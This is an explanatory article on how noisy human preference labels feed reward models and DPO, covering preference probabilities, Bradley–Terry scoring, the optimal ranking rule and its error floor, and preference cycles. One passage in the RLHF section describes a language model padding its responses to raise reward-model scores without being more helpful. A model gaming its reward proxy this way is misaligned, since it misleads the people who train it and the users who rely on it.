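# Noisy human preference labels: preference probabilities and the best possible ranking decision

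## Background: how comparisons become training data

Companies that build conversational AI systems train them partly on human preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. Tens of thousands of these labels can teach a language model what kind of answer people like, without anyone having to write down what makes an answer good. The usual reason for collecting comparisons is that people often find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give either one a calibrated score (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

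People also disagree about which response is better. Of ten readers shown the same pair, seven may pick the first response and three the second without any of them making a mistake. The preference probability of a pair is the chance that a randomly drawn judgement favours the first response over the second. Training records usually omit this probability, although it determines how well anyone can predict the next label on that pair and affects what a model can learn from the labels.

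### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a language model is given the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" twice. The model writes by randomly drawing one word fragment after another, with probabilities that depend on the text so far, so the two responses usually differ. Response a is four sentences long and compares sunlight to a crowd of bouncing balls, while response b is longer and more exact, with a paragraph on wavelengths. An annotator, typically a paid contractor, reads both and picks a. The dataset gains one row, called a preference triple, which contains the prompt, the winner (a) and the loser (b).

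Projects collect comparisons in different ways. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model. At every turn, the worker saw two candidate replies, from the same model or from two different ones, and chose the "more helpful and honest" one, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. For a separate dataset on harmful behaviour, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the worse reply. Early in the project, roughly twenty people had produced about 80% of the data.

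For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI collected rankings instead. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time. They then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine. All the pairs from a ranking come from one person at one sitting, but the researchers first shuffled them into one large dataset as if they were unrelated, and the model trained on it overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training gave better results.

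### What the triple leaves out

Suppose seven in ten annotators would choose the short answer about the sky. If one of those seven gets the task, the row in the dataset is the same as it would be if all ten preferred that answer. If one of the other three gets it, the row names b as the winner and doesn't show that this is a minority view.

This information is hard to recover afterwards because few datasets keep several people's labels for the same pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares different groups of annotators, relies partly on MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs on a five-point scale. The paper also tried two other well-known datasets, PRISM and HelpSteer2, but could use neither. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 contains only aggregated scores, with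 no record of who gave them.

A triple also omits how sure the annotator was. Anthropic's interface let workers mark how strong their preference was, but Bai and colleagues used these ratings only to discard comparisons with the weakest available preference. They gave the remaining comparisons equal weight, whether the preference was mild or strong.

Even a confidence rating would not settle why annotators disagree. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read the texts, lists three possible causes: real differences of opinion, low confidence and uneven quality of work. Longer reading paths and looping back through the text were associated with disagreement between annotators, while re-reading was associated with agreement. These are only associations, but they suggest that the process of judging contains information that is lost when only the winner and loser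 are recorded.

An early and influential system let people record ties. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program. They recorded each comparison as the two clips and a pair of weights. A clear choice put all the weight on one clip, and "equally good" put half on each. They left pairs that the person could not compare out of the database. Datasets of text responses have mostly dropped the "equally good" option. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that indifferent answers are uncommon in human preference data, since they seem to carry no useful information about the two responses. One exception is the annotation form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), which offers both "tie"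 and "both bad / cannot judge".

Discarding ties removes judgements mainly from close contests and makes people look more decisive than they were. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two models. Among match-ups in which neither model had a clear lead, the median share of ties was 21.1%, and ties became rarer as the lead grew. If readers are instead forced to choose, those who see no difference have to pick an answer anyway, and the dataset records that pick as a preference.

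### Turning triples into scores

The older of the two main ways to use triples starts by training a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it produces one number for a prompt and a response. It is a scoring function: it ranks responses by their numbers. To fit the numbers to human choices, researchers need a rule that links scores to probabilities, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, a) for the score of response a to prompt x. The model then assumes that

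P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))).

The difference r(x, a) − r(x, b) is the reward gap, and the function on the right is the logistic function. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half. A gap of 0.85 gives 1 / (1 + 0.427), or about 0.70, which matches the seven readers in ten who preferred the short answer about the sky. A gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Elo ratings in chess convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in the same way. Bai and colleagues put one unit of reward at about 174 Elo points, so a gap of 0.85 corresponds to a lead of roughly 150 points.

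The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label. If the reward model predicts a 70% chance that the annotator will pick a, the loss is −log 0.70, about 0.36, when the annotator picks a, and −log 0.30, about 1.20, when the annotator picks b. A model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.69 on every comparison. Training on a triple pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's. When two annotators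 disagree about the same pair, the dataset holds two rows that push the same two scores in opposite directions, and the loss is calculated the same way whether the disagreement came from a slip or a difference in taste.

The logistic formula is an assumption about people. Christiano and colleagues modified it by adding a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people still make errors when one option is far better. With this change, the predicted probability for a gap of 0.85 is 0.68 instead of 0.70, and the prediction never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap.

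### Training the language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example of how this goes wrong when left unchecked. Suppose annotators often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones left out something important. The reward model may learn that length predicts preference, and the language model then drifts towards padding its responses, which raises their scores without making them more helpful.

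The standard precaution is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the same language model as it stood before this stage of training. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and q(y | x) for the reference model's probability. Training then maximises the average, over the model's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ).

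The second term grows when the model gives high probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model, and the constant β controls the strength of this penalty. The averaged logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the model's responses close to the kinds of text that people judged in the reward model's training data, and it helps preserve their variety.

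This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model is the reference model tilted towards high reward. With β = 1, a reward gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of a against b by about 2.3. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 4,900. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible response, so RLHF approaches the solution through repeated sampling and updating.

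Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round the sum. They solved the equation for the reward instead of the model, which gives

r(x, y) = β log( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the reward of b from the reward of a and it cancels, leaving the reward gap in terms of two probabilities that any language model can supply for any given response:

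r(x, a) − r(x, b) = β [ log( p(a | x) / q(a | x) ) − log( p(b | x) / q(b | x) ) ].

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimises the same log loss, but adjusts the language model itself. It needs no separate reward model and generates no new responses during training. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with more weight on pairs that the model has in the wrong order. A pair in the right order by a gap of 0.85 gets a weight of 0.30, while a pair in the wrong order by the same gap gets 0.70. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF at summarising and single-turn dialogue, and better at controlling the sentiment of a text.

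The drawback of DPO is that, in its basic form, it uses only the recorded pairs, whereas RLHF can also score new responses that the language model learns to write. But noisy labels enter both methods in the same way. Both take triples as input, normally assume the Bradley–Terry formula, and minimise log loss on the label that one annotator happened to give.

### Ancestry of the method

None of the statistics is new. Pukdee and colleagues trace the study of paired comparisons to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, who wanted to quantify sensations and attitudes that people can compare but cannot measure directly. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry model in 1952. In the 2000s, statisticians began studying ranking as a learning problem, with applications to search engines and credit scoring. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, by Clémençon, Lugosi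 and Vayatis, defined the task as deciding which of two items is better and judged a rule by how often it gets a randomly drawn pair wrong.

The 2017 work on robots and video games combined this tradition with modern neural networks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to pretrained language models, using 5,000 human choices, each among four continuations of a text, to train a model to write in a given style. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a large set of comparisons between summaries and reported that the resulting model's summaries beat the human-written reference summaries. In 2022, InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant extended the approach to general-purpose systems.

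In the InstructGPT work of Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the annotators whose labels they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of annotators they had never seen with 69.6%. The annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and at Anthropic, researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of labels. A better model or more data might have brought the accuracy close to 100%, or most of the errors might have been unavoidable. Telling which requires knowing how accurately someone with perfect knowledge of the annotators and both responses could predict the next label.

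## The probability that one response is preferred

Such a person would know the preference probability of every pair. For a prompt x and responses a and b, write

η(x, a, b) = P(a judgement favours a, given the prompt x and the pair a, b).

η is the Greek letter eta. The prompt and the two texts stay fixed, and everything else about the judgement is random. If every judgement must have a winner, then η(x, b, a) = 1 − η(x, a, b). In the example about the sky, η is 0.7 for the short answer against the long one, and 0.3 the other way round.

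### What varies between judgements

The most obvious source of variation is who gets the task. If c(z) is the chance that person z picks a when asked about this pair, then η is the average of c(z) over everyone who might be asked, weighted by how often each person is asked. The weights can matter a lot. In Anthropic's early data, about twenty workers did most of the labelling, so η mostly reflected their preferences.

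The same person may also answer differently on another day, so c(z) need not be 0 or 1. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use memories of a user, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. If everyone chose their usual favourite with the same probability each time, that probability would be 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and the scale included "about the same", so a person who moved from a slight preference to indifference did not count as consistent. Judgements of "slightly better" were also less stable than judgements of "much better".

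There is little other evidence on this point. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator in the PRISM dataset who scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. People rarely rate the same output twice in the more widely used datasets, according to the paper.

Display order also affects preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in preference between the two positions, some of which may come from annotators favouring one side of the screen. This is much smaller than the 25% to 75% that earlier work found for language models acting as judges. If the interface shuffles the responses, η averages over both orders. Someone who picks response a 72.5% of the time when it is on the left and 67.5% when it is on the right has a c(z) of 0.70. If the interface always puts response a on the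 left, η includes the position bias.

The instructions usually stay the same within a project but differ between projects. Annotators might well favour the long answer about the sky if told to reward scientific accuracy, and might favour the short one if told to think of the ten-year-old. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the instructions, the comparison protocol and the choice of candidate responses together "ballot design". A value of η is therefore specific to a group of people and the way they were asked.

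### Different populations with the same η

If η = 0.7, everyone might be undecided and pick a 70% of the time, or 70% of people might always pick a while the other 30% always pick b. If each person labels the pair once, anonymously, both populations produce a's and b's in the same proportions, so collecting more labels does not help tell them apart. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that any test based on such labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two populations.

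A third population includes people who see no difference between the responses but have to choose anyway. If 40% of people always pick a and the other 60% toss a coin, η is again 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The table compares the three populations.

| Population | η | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves on a repeat | Would say "no difference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
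| Everyone picks a 70% of the time | 0.70 | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick a, 30% always pick b | 0.70 | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick a, 60% toss a coin | 0.70 | 42% | 30% | 60% |

Repeated questions distinguish the populations because the gap between the two disagreement rates equals twice the variance of c(z). If everyone has the same c(z), the variance and the gap are both zero. In the divided population, c(z) is 1 for 70% of people and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.21 and the gap is 42 percentage points. Repeated questions alone cannot identify the coin-tossers, because some mixture of decided and undecided people with no ties would give the same 30%. Identifying them requires an option to abstain or declare a tie.

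This result depends on a model of annotators, and Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated data. The model assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given who the person is, so someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are. Stable differences between people may also come from different readings of the instructions rather than different values.

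*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proved that anonymous labels do not allow any M-estimator, a class that includes most practical learning methods, to consistently estimate the variance of the reward gap across annotators. Two labels from the same person can make this estimation possible, even if they concern different prompts. A project that records which annotator gave each label may already have the necessary data.

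All three populations lead to the same prediction for the next anonymous label. The differences between them matter when a developer is deciding whether to give different people different answers.

### Strength, confidence and recording errors

A preference probability measures how often people prefer one response to another, not how strongly. If ten readers all find response a very slightly better than response b, η is 1, but if five strongly prefer a and five strongly prefer b, η is 0.5.

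Strength and η are still related. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) checked this in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators also state how strong their preference is. They held out one annotator's vote at a time and kept the cases in which the remaining annotators all favoured the same response. The held-out annotator agreed in 96.35% of 3,236 votes where the stated preference was weak, and in all 3,929 where it was stronger. Requiring unanimity among the remaining annotators had already removed many of the contested pairs, so the agreement rate for weak preferences in general could be much lower.

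Separate ratings are not a reliable guide to η either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale. A direct comparison can reveal differences too small to show up on the rating scale.

A reward model's confidence is an estimate of η, and the estimate may be poor. If the model predicts that response a will win with 95% probability, but seven in ten annotators would choose a, the model is overconfident. Retraining it may change the estimate, but η stays at 0.7 unless the annotators or the procedure change.

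The flip rate ε covers errors made after the judgement, such as pressing the wrong key or saving the two responses in the wrong order. If flips are equally likely in both directions, the recorded share of labels for a is

η(1 − ε) + (1 − η)ε.

With η = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 0.66. A unanimous preference with a flip rate of 0.3 gives a recorded share of 0.70, the same as seven readers in ten choosing a with no recording errors. In the second case, the three readers who chose b meant to, so their labels are not errors. A guess is harder to classify when the annotator has only skimmed both texts. The definitions used here count careless judgements as part of η and reserve ε for judgements that were recorded wrongly.

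### Reward gaps and what people compare

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each value of η corresponds to exactly one reward gap. This makes it tempting to treat η as a measurement of how much better one response is. Khorasani and colleagues use a more general model in which judgements are noisier for some prompts than for others:

η(x, a, b) = logistic( (r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / s(x) ).

Here s(x) is the noise scale for the prompt. A gap of 0.85 with a scale of 1 gives an η of 0.70, and so does a gap of 1.7 with a scale of 2. We can learn only the ratio of the gap to the scale from people's choices, because doubling all the rewards and the noise for a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If the gap stays at 0.85 and the scale rises to 2, η falls to about 0.60. A low η may therefore mean that the responses are similar in quality or that the prompt is hard to judge.

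Before language models took over the field, researchers also disputed which quantity belonged inside the logistic function. Work on robots and games usually assumed that people compared the partial return of two clips, meaning the total reward collected during each one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

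regret = V(start) − ( partial return + V(end) ),

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that position onwards. Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and every step costs 1. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2. The first has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, and most viewers would presumably favour the first.

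Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards in dollars, so the researchers knew which rewards people were supposed to have in mind. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. On choices held out from fitting, the log loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing at 50%. This means they typically gave the observed choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The regret model predicted best, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the remaining loss came from people's own inconsistency.

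The two quantities lead to the same predictions when actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same position and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to a one-off question meet these conditions, so the dispute matters less for them. It matters more for a reply in the middle of a conversation, which can also affect how well the rest of the conversation goes.

### How the dataset was built

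So far, someone has chosen a pair and a person has then judged it. Learning algorithms receive only the finished triples, and Pukdee and colleagues define the preference probability from those. Let P(x, a, b) be the probability that a triple has the prompt x, the winner a and the loser b. Then

η(x, a, b) = P(x, a, b) / ( P(x, a, b) + P(x, b, a) ).

η is the share of triples containing this pair in which a is the winner. Pukdee and colleagues call it the conditional preference distribution, or CPRD. It equals the η defined earlier if a project picks its pairs without regard to how people will judge them and keeps every judgement, because how often the pair comes up then scales the numerator and denominator equally and cancels out.

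Filtering can break this equality. Suppose the seven readers who prefer the short answer have strong preferences and the three who prefer the long one have slight preferences. If a project drops all slight preferences, it keeps seven triples, all with the short answer as the winner, and η in the data rises from 0.7 to 1.

The two definitions can differ completely when a project produces winners and losers separately. For example, a strong model might write the winners and a weak model the losers, with nobody comparing the results. Suppose that for one prompt the strong model writes a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4, and the weak model writes them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The triple with a as winner has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the triple with b as winner has probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In the remaining cases both models write the same text, which gives no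 comparison. So η = 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or about 0.78.

Changing the weak model can greatly change this result. If it writes a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, the two triples have probabilities of 0.12 and 0.32, and η drops to 0.27. The strong model still writes a more often than b, but the weak model now writes a even more often, so a is usually the loser. A reward model trained on these triples would learn to rank b first, although no reader's opinion has changed.

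### When one score per response is enough

Separately drawn winners and losers always fit the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that the score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. In the first example above, a scores log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 and b scores log(0.4/0.7) = −0.56. The logistic function converts the difference of 1.25 back into 0.78, the probability that a is preferred to b.

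Other datasets may or may not fit. The exact condition is that the odds of a beating b must split into one positive term for each response:

P(x, a, b) / P(x, b, a) = h(x, a) / h(x, b).

The score of each response is then log h. Odds must therefore multiply along a chain. If the odds are 3.5 to 1 for a over b and 2 to 1 for b over c, they must be 7 to 1 for a over c, which means an η of 0.875. If people actually choose a over c only 75% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three probabilities, even though the preferences are consistent with ranking a first, b second and c third. Preference cycles, in which c also beats a, are a more serious failure.

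Many datasets cannot reveal such failures within a single prompt. In the training data that Khorasani and colleagues used, most prompts had only one distinct pair of responses. For any single η strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reward gap that matches it, so one pair can't contradict the model. Evidence against the model has to come from prompts with at least three linked comparisons, or from the errors of one scoring function fitted across many prompts.

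Pukdee and colleagues single out as doubtful the practice of making the winner by editing the loser. Suppose an annotator corrects a wrong date in a response, and the project records the corrected version as the winner and the original as the loser. The winner then depends heavily on the loser. If the reverse triple never occurs, η is exactly 1, which no finite reward gap can produce. Dependence alone doesn't prove that the Bradley–Terry model fails, because the odds might still split in the required way, but it removes the main reason to expect the model to hold. Pukdee and colleagues also warn that independence may be difficult to test because text is such complex data.

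### Pairs made by picking the best of several

Many projects use best-of-N sampling to build preference pairs. A model writes N responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the best one as the winner. The loser is either the worst response or a random choice from the rest. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) asked what a reward model learns from such pairs, assuming that the judge always picks the response with the highest true reward.

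They began with a simplified version in which the loser is a fresh response from the same model, drawn without regard to the winner. Winners and losers are then independent, so the Bradley–Terry model holds. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the learned score is

log( probability of the response under best-of-N / probability of the response under the original model ).

This score ranks responses in the same order as the true reward, but the gaps between scores depend on N. If response a is better than 90% of what the model writes, response b is better than 50%, and each individual response is very rare, then the odds of a over b are (0.9/0.5)^(N−1). η is then about 0.64 for N = 2, 0.85 for N = 4 and 0.98 for N = 8, even though the true rewards and the judge are the same in all three cases. Using a different model to write the candidates would also change the gaps, because the percentages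 are measured against that model's responses.

In the versions that projects use, winner and loser come from the same batch, and the winner always has the higher true reward. The better response therefore has an η of 1 in every pair, and the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits. With unbounded scores, training can always reduce the loss further by widening the gaps. With bounded scores, the result approaches that of the corresponding version with independently drawn losers as N grows. The difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) for random losers, and exponentially when the loser is the worst of the batch.

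Unlike the perfect judge assumed here, human annotators sometimes pick the response with the lower true reward, especially when the two rewards are close. The same two responses can then appear in either order across the dataset, which brings η back below 1.

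## The best possible ranking decision and its error

Suppose someone knows η for every pair and has to predict which response the next annotator will choose. For the two answers about the sky, η is 0.7 in favour of the short one. Predicting the short answer is wrong 30% of the time, compared with 70% for the long one, so the short answer is the better prediction. Clémençon and colleagues applied this comparison to every pair to prove that no ranking rule has a lower error rate than one that always picks the more probable response.

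### Why no rule can do better

A ranking rule d takes a prompt and two responses and returns the response it ranks first. Its error, L(d), is the probability that its choice differs from the winner given by a fresh label on a randomly drawn pair. Clémençon and colleagues had documents and loan applicants in mind, where each item has its own hidden label and the task is to guess which of two labels is higher. In preference data, the label belongs to the pair. The proof still works because it uses only the probability of each outcome for a given pair.

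For a given pair, ranking a first is wrong with probability 1 − η, and ranking b first is wrong with probability η. Averaging over pairs gives

L(d) = E[ 1{d = a}(1 − η) + 1{d = b} η ].

E stands for the average over prompts and pairs, weighted by how often each one comes up. The symbol 1{...} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two terms counts for any pair. The lowest possible error on a pair is the smaller of η and 1 − η. A rule achieves it by ranking a first when η is above one half and b first when η is below one half. Since the rule may decide each pair separately, making the smaller error on every pair also gives the smallest average. This is the Bayes-optimal ranking decision, d*, and its average error is the error floor:

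L* = E[ min(η, 1 − η) ].

Randomising the choice does not reduce the error below that of the better fixed choice. A rule that picks a with probability q has an error of q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η, which always lies between the errors of the two fixed choices. For example, if readers prefer the short answer 70% of the time, randomly predicting the short answer 70% of the time and the long one 30% of the time would be wrong in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases, compared with 30% for always predicting the short answer.

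When η is exactly one half, both choices are wrong half the time, so the optimal rule can make either. However, Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2016), in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*, require a ranking rule to prefer the same item when the two swap places. The optimal rule does this whenever η differs from one half, because swapping the items turns η into 1 − η. For ties, it needs a fixed convention, such as ranking the alphabetically earlier text higher.

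### Four pairs

The smaller of η and 1 − η equals one half minus the distance of η from one half. The floor is therefore

L* = 1/2 − E|η − 1/2|,

and the best possible accuracy is one half plus the average preference margin. The table works this out for four pairs that come up equally often.

| η | Optimal decision | Error on this pair | Preference margin | Added to the overall error if reversed |
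|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | a first | 5% | 0.45 | 22.5 points |
| 0.80 | a first | 20% | 0.30 | 15 points |
| 0.60 | a first | 40% | 0.10 | 5 points |
| 0.50 | either | 50% | 0 | 0 points |

The average of the four errors is 28.75%, so the best possible accuracy is 71.25%. A reward model with this accuracy would already have every pair in the right order, even though its accuracy might look mediocre.

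The last column comes from the formula for excess error. Reversing the optimal decision on a pair replaces the smaller of η and 1 − η with the larger, which raises the error on that pair by |2η − 1|, or twice the preference margin. So

L(d) − L* = E[ |2η − 1| 1{d ≠ d*} ].

*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) uses the same formula for two-way classification in general. Reversing the ranking of the first pair in the table raises the error on that pair by 90 percentage points. The pair makes up a quarter of the data, so the overall error rises by 22.5 points.

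Counting how many decisions match the optimal ones can therefore be misleading. A rule that gets only the 0.95 pair wrong matches the optimal decision on three of the four pairs, but its error is 51.25%, which is worse than tossing a coin. A rule that gets the 0.80 and 0.60 pairs wrong matches on only two pairs but has a lower error, 48.75%.

### What the floor depends on

The optimal decision for a pair depends only on its η, but the floor also depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Pukdee and colleagues call these frequencies the comparison distribution. If the 0.95 pair made up 70% of the comparisons and the other three 10% each, the floor would fall to 14.5%. If the 0.50 pair made up 70% instead, the floor would rise to 41.5%, even though the readers and responses are the same. An accuracy of 80% could therefore be impossible on one test set and poor on another.

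The error must also be measured on labels the model was not trained on. With one label per pair, a model can memorise the dataset and reach zero error on it, well below the floor. Each memorised label copies one randomly chosen reader, who is sometimes in the minority. On new labels for the same four pairs, the memorised answers would be wrong with probability 2η(1 − η) on each pair, which averages 34.9%.

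Fresh labels must also come from the same population. Suppose a team estimates η from its contractors' labels and gets 0.6 for some pair, but η is 0.4 among the product's users. The optimal decision for the contractors is wrong for 60% of the users, while the opposite decision would be wrong for only 40%. Collecting more labels from the contractors would make the team more confident in the wrong order.

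The rule also uses only the prompt and the two responses. If 70% of people always pick a and 30% always pick b, a rule that also used the judge's identity and preferences would make no errors. If each person picks a 70% of the time, knowing who is judging doesn't help, and the lowest possible error rate stays at 30%. Additional information can lower this rate but never raise it, because a rule can always ignore the information.

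The floor also depends on how ties are treated. Clémençon and colleagues allow two items to have equal labels and count no error on such a pair. In the population where 40% of people always pick a and the other 60% see no difference, η is 0.7 and the floor is 30% if the annotation form forces a choice. If the form offers a tie and the evaluation ignores ties, ranking a first is never counted as an error, and the floor is zero. Clémençon and colleagues also consider items that carry only a "good" or "bad" label, for which the floor cannot exceed 25%. In the worst case, half of all pairs have equal labels and produce no error, and the rule gets half of the rest wrong.

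Finally, the optimal rule requires knowing which side of one half each η is on. A project has only an estimate, η̂, and the natural approach is to rank a first when η̂ is above one half. Audibert and Tsybakov give a standard bound on the cost of doing this:

L(d̂) − L* ≤ 2 E|η̂ − η|,

where d̂ is the rule based on the estimate. If the estimates are off by 0.05 on average, the excess error is at most 10 percentage points. The bound holds because a wrong decision requires η̂ and η to be on opposite sides of one half, which means that the estimate is off by at least the preference margin. The actual cost is often much lower. An estimate of 0.95 for the pair about the sky is off by 0.25 and costs nothing, because the short answer still comes first. An estimate of 0.48 for a pair with an η of 0.52 does reverse the decision, but the error on that pair rises by only 4 points. How quickly the excess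 error shrinks as the dataset grows depends on how common such close pairs are.

### From pairs to a ranking

The optimal rule decides each pair separately, and the proof allows it to rank a above b, b above c, and c above a. A reward model can't produce such a cycle because it gives each response a single number.

This restriction can reduce accuracy even when every reader is perfectly consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. One third of readers rank three responses in the order a, b, c, another third in the order b, c, a, and the last third in the order c, a, b. Two thirds of readers then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a.

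If the three pairs come up equally often, the optimal pairwise rule follows the majority each time and is wrong one third of the time. No scoring function can follow all three majorities. The order a, b, c gets the first two right and the third wrong, for an average error of

(1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 4/9.

The orders b, c, a and c, a, b also have an error of 4/9. The other three orders each reverse two majorities, for an error of 5/9. Giving two or all three responses equal scores and breaking ties with a coin toss gives an error of 1/2. The best scoring function therefore has an error of 4/9 (44.4%), while the lowest possible error is 33.3%, and no amount of training data would close the gap.

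With three equally frequent pairs and readers who each have a strict ranking, this is the largest possible gap between the best scoring function's error and the floor. Any one reader can agree with at most two of the statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a", so the three probabilities add up to at most 2, and the smallest is at most 2/3. The best scoring function reverses the pair whose probability is closest to 1/2. If the probabilities in the cycle were 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, it would reverse the last pair, and its error would be 38.3%, against a floor of 35%.

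An optimal scoring function orders every pair of responses as the optimal decision does. Liu and colleagues proved that, if no η equals one half, such a function exists for a set of responses exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. A cycle rules it out because the scores would have to fall at every step yet return to their starting value. If there is no cycle, some response must beat all the others. Otherwise we could keep moving from each response to one that beats it, and because the number of responses is finite, we would eventually revisit one and complete a cycle. We can give the unbeaten response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

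Checking every group of three responses is enough to detect a cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a smaller cycle. If a beats c, then a, c and d do. The same argument shortens any longer cycle to three responses. Liu and colleagues state this as a general result.

This condition is much weaker than the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example, the odds failed to multiply along the chain from a to b to c, but scores of 3, 2 and 1 still put every pair in the right order, so they reach the error floor. Scores of 300, 20 and 1 would also reach it, because any strictly increasing transformation of an optimal scoring function is also optimal, as Clémençon and colleagues point out.

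They give another example in which the order is simpler than the probabilities. Translated to responses, each response has an average quality m, and a reader's impression of it varies around that average along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Readers choose whichever response makes the better impression, so

η = Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, η is about 0.76 and the error on the pair is 24%. If both standard deviations are 2, η falls to about 0.64 and the error rises to 36%. Ranking by average quality is optimal in both cases. Some responses may also provoke more varied reactions than others, which means that the difference in average quality no longer determines η, but the order stays the same.

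How often cycles occur among real readers is less clear. Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random and found a cycle in about 6% of draws. They also proved that, for any fixed panel of at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. In the proof, each labeller draws a ranking from the Luce model, which fills the places from the top down, choosing each response from those that remain with probability proportional to a positive weight.

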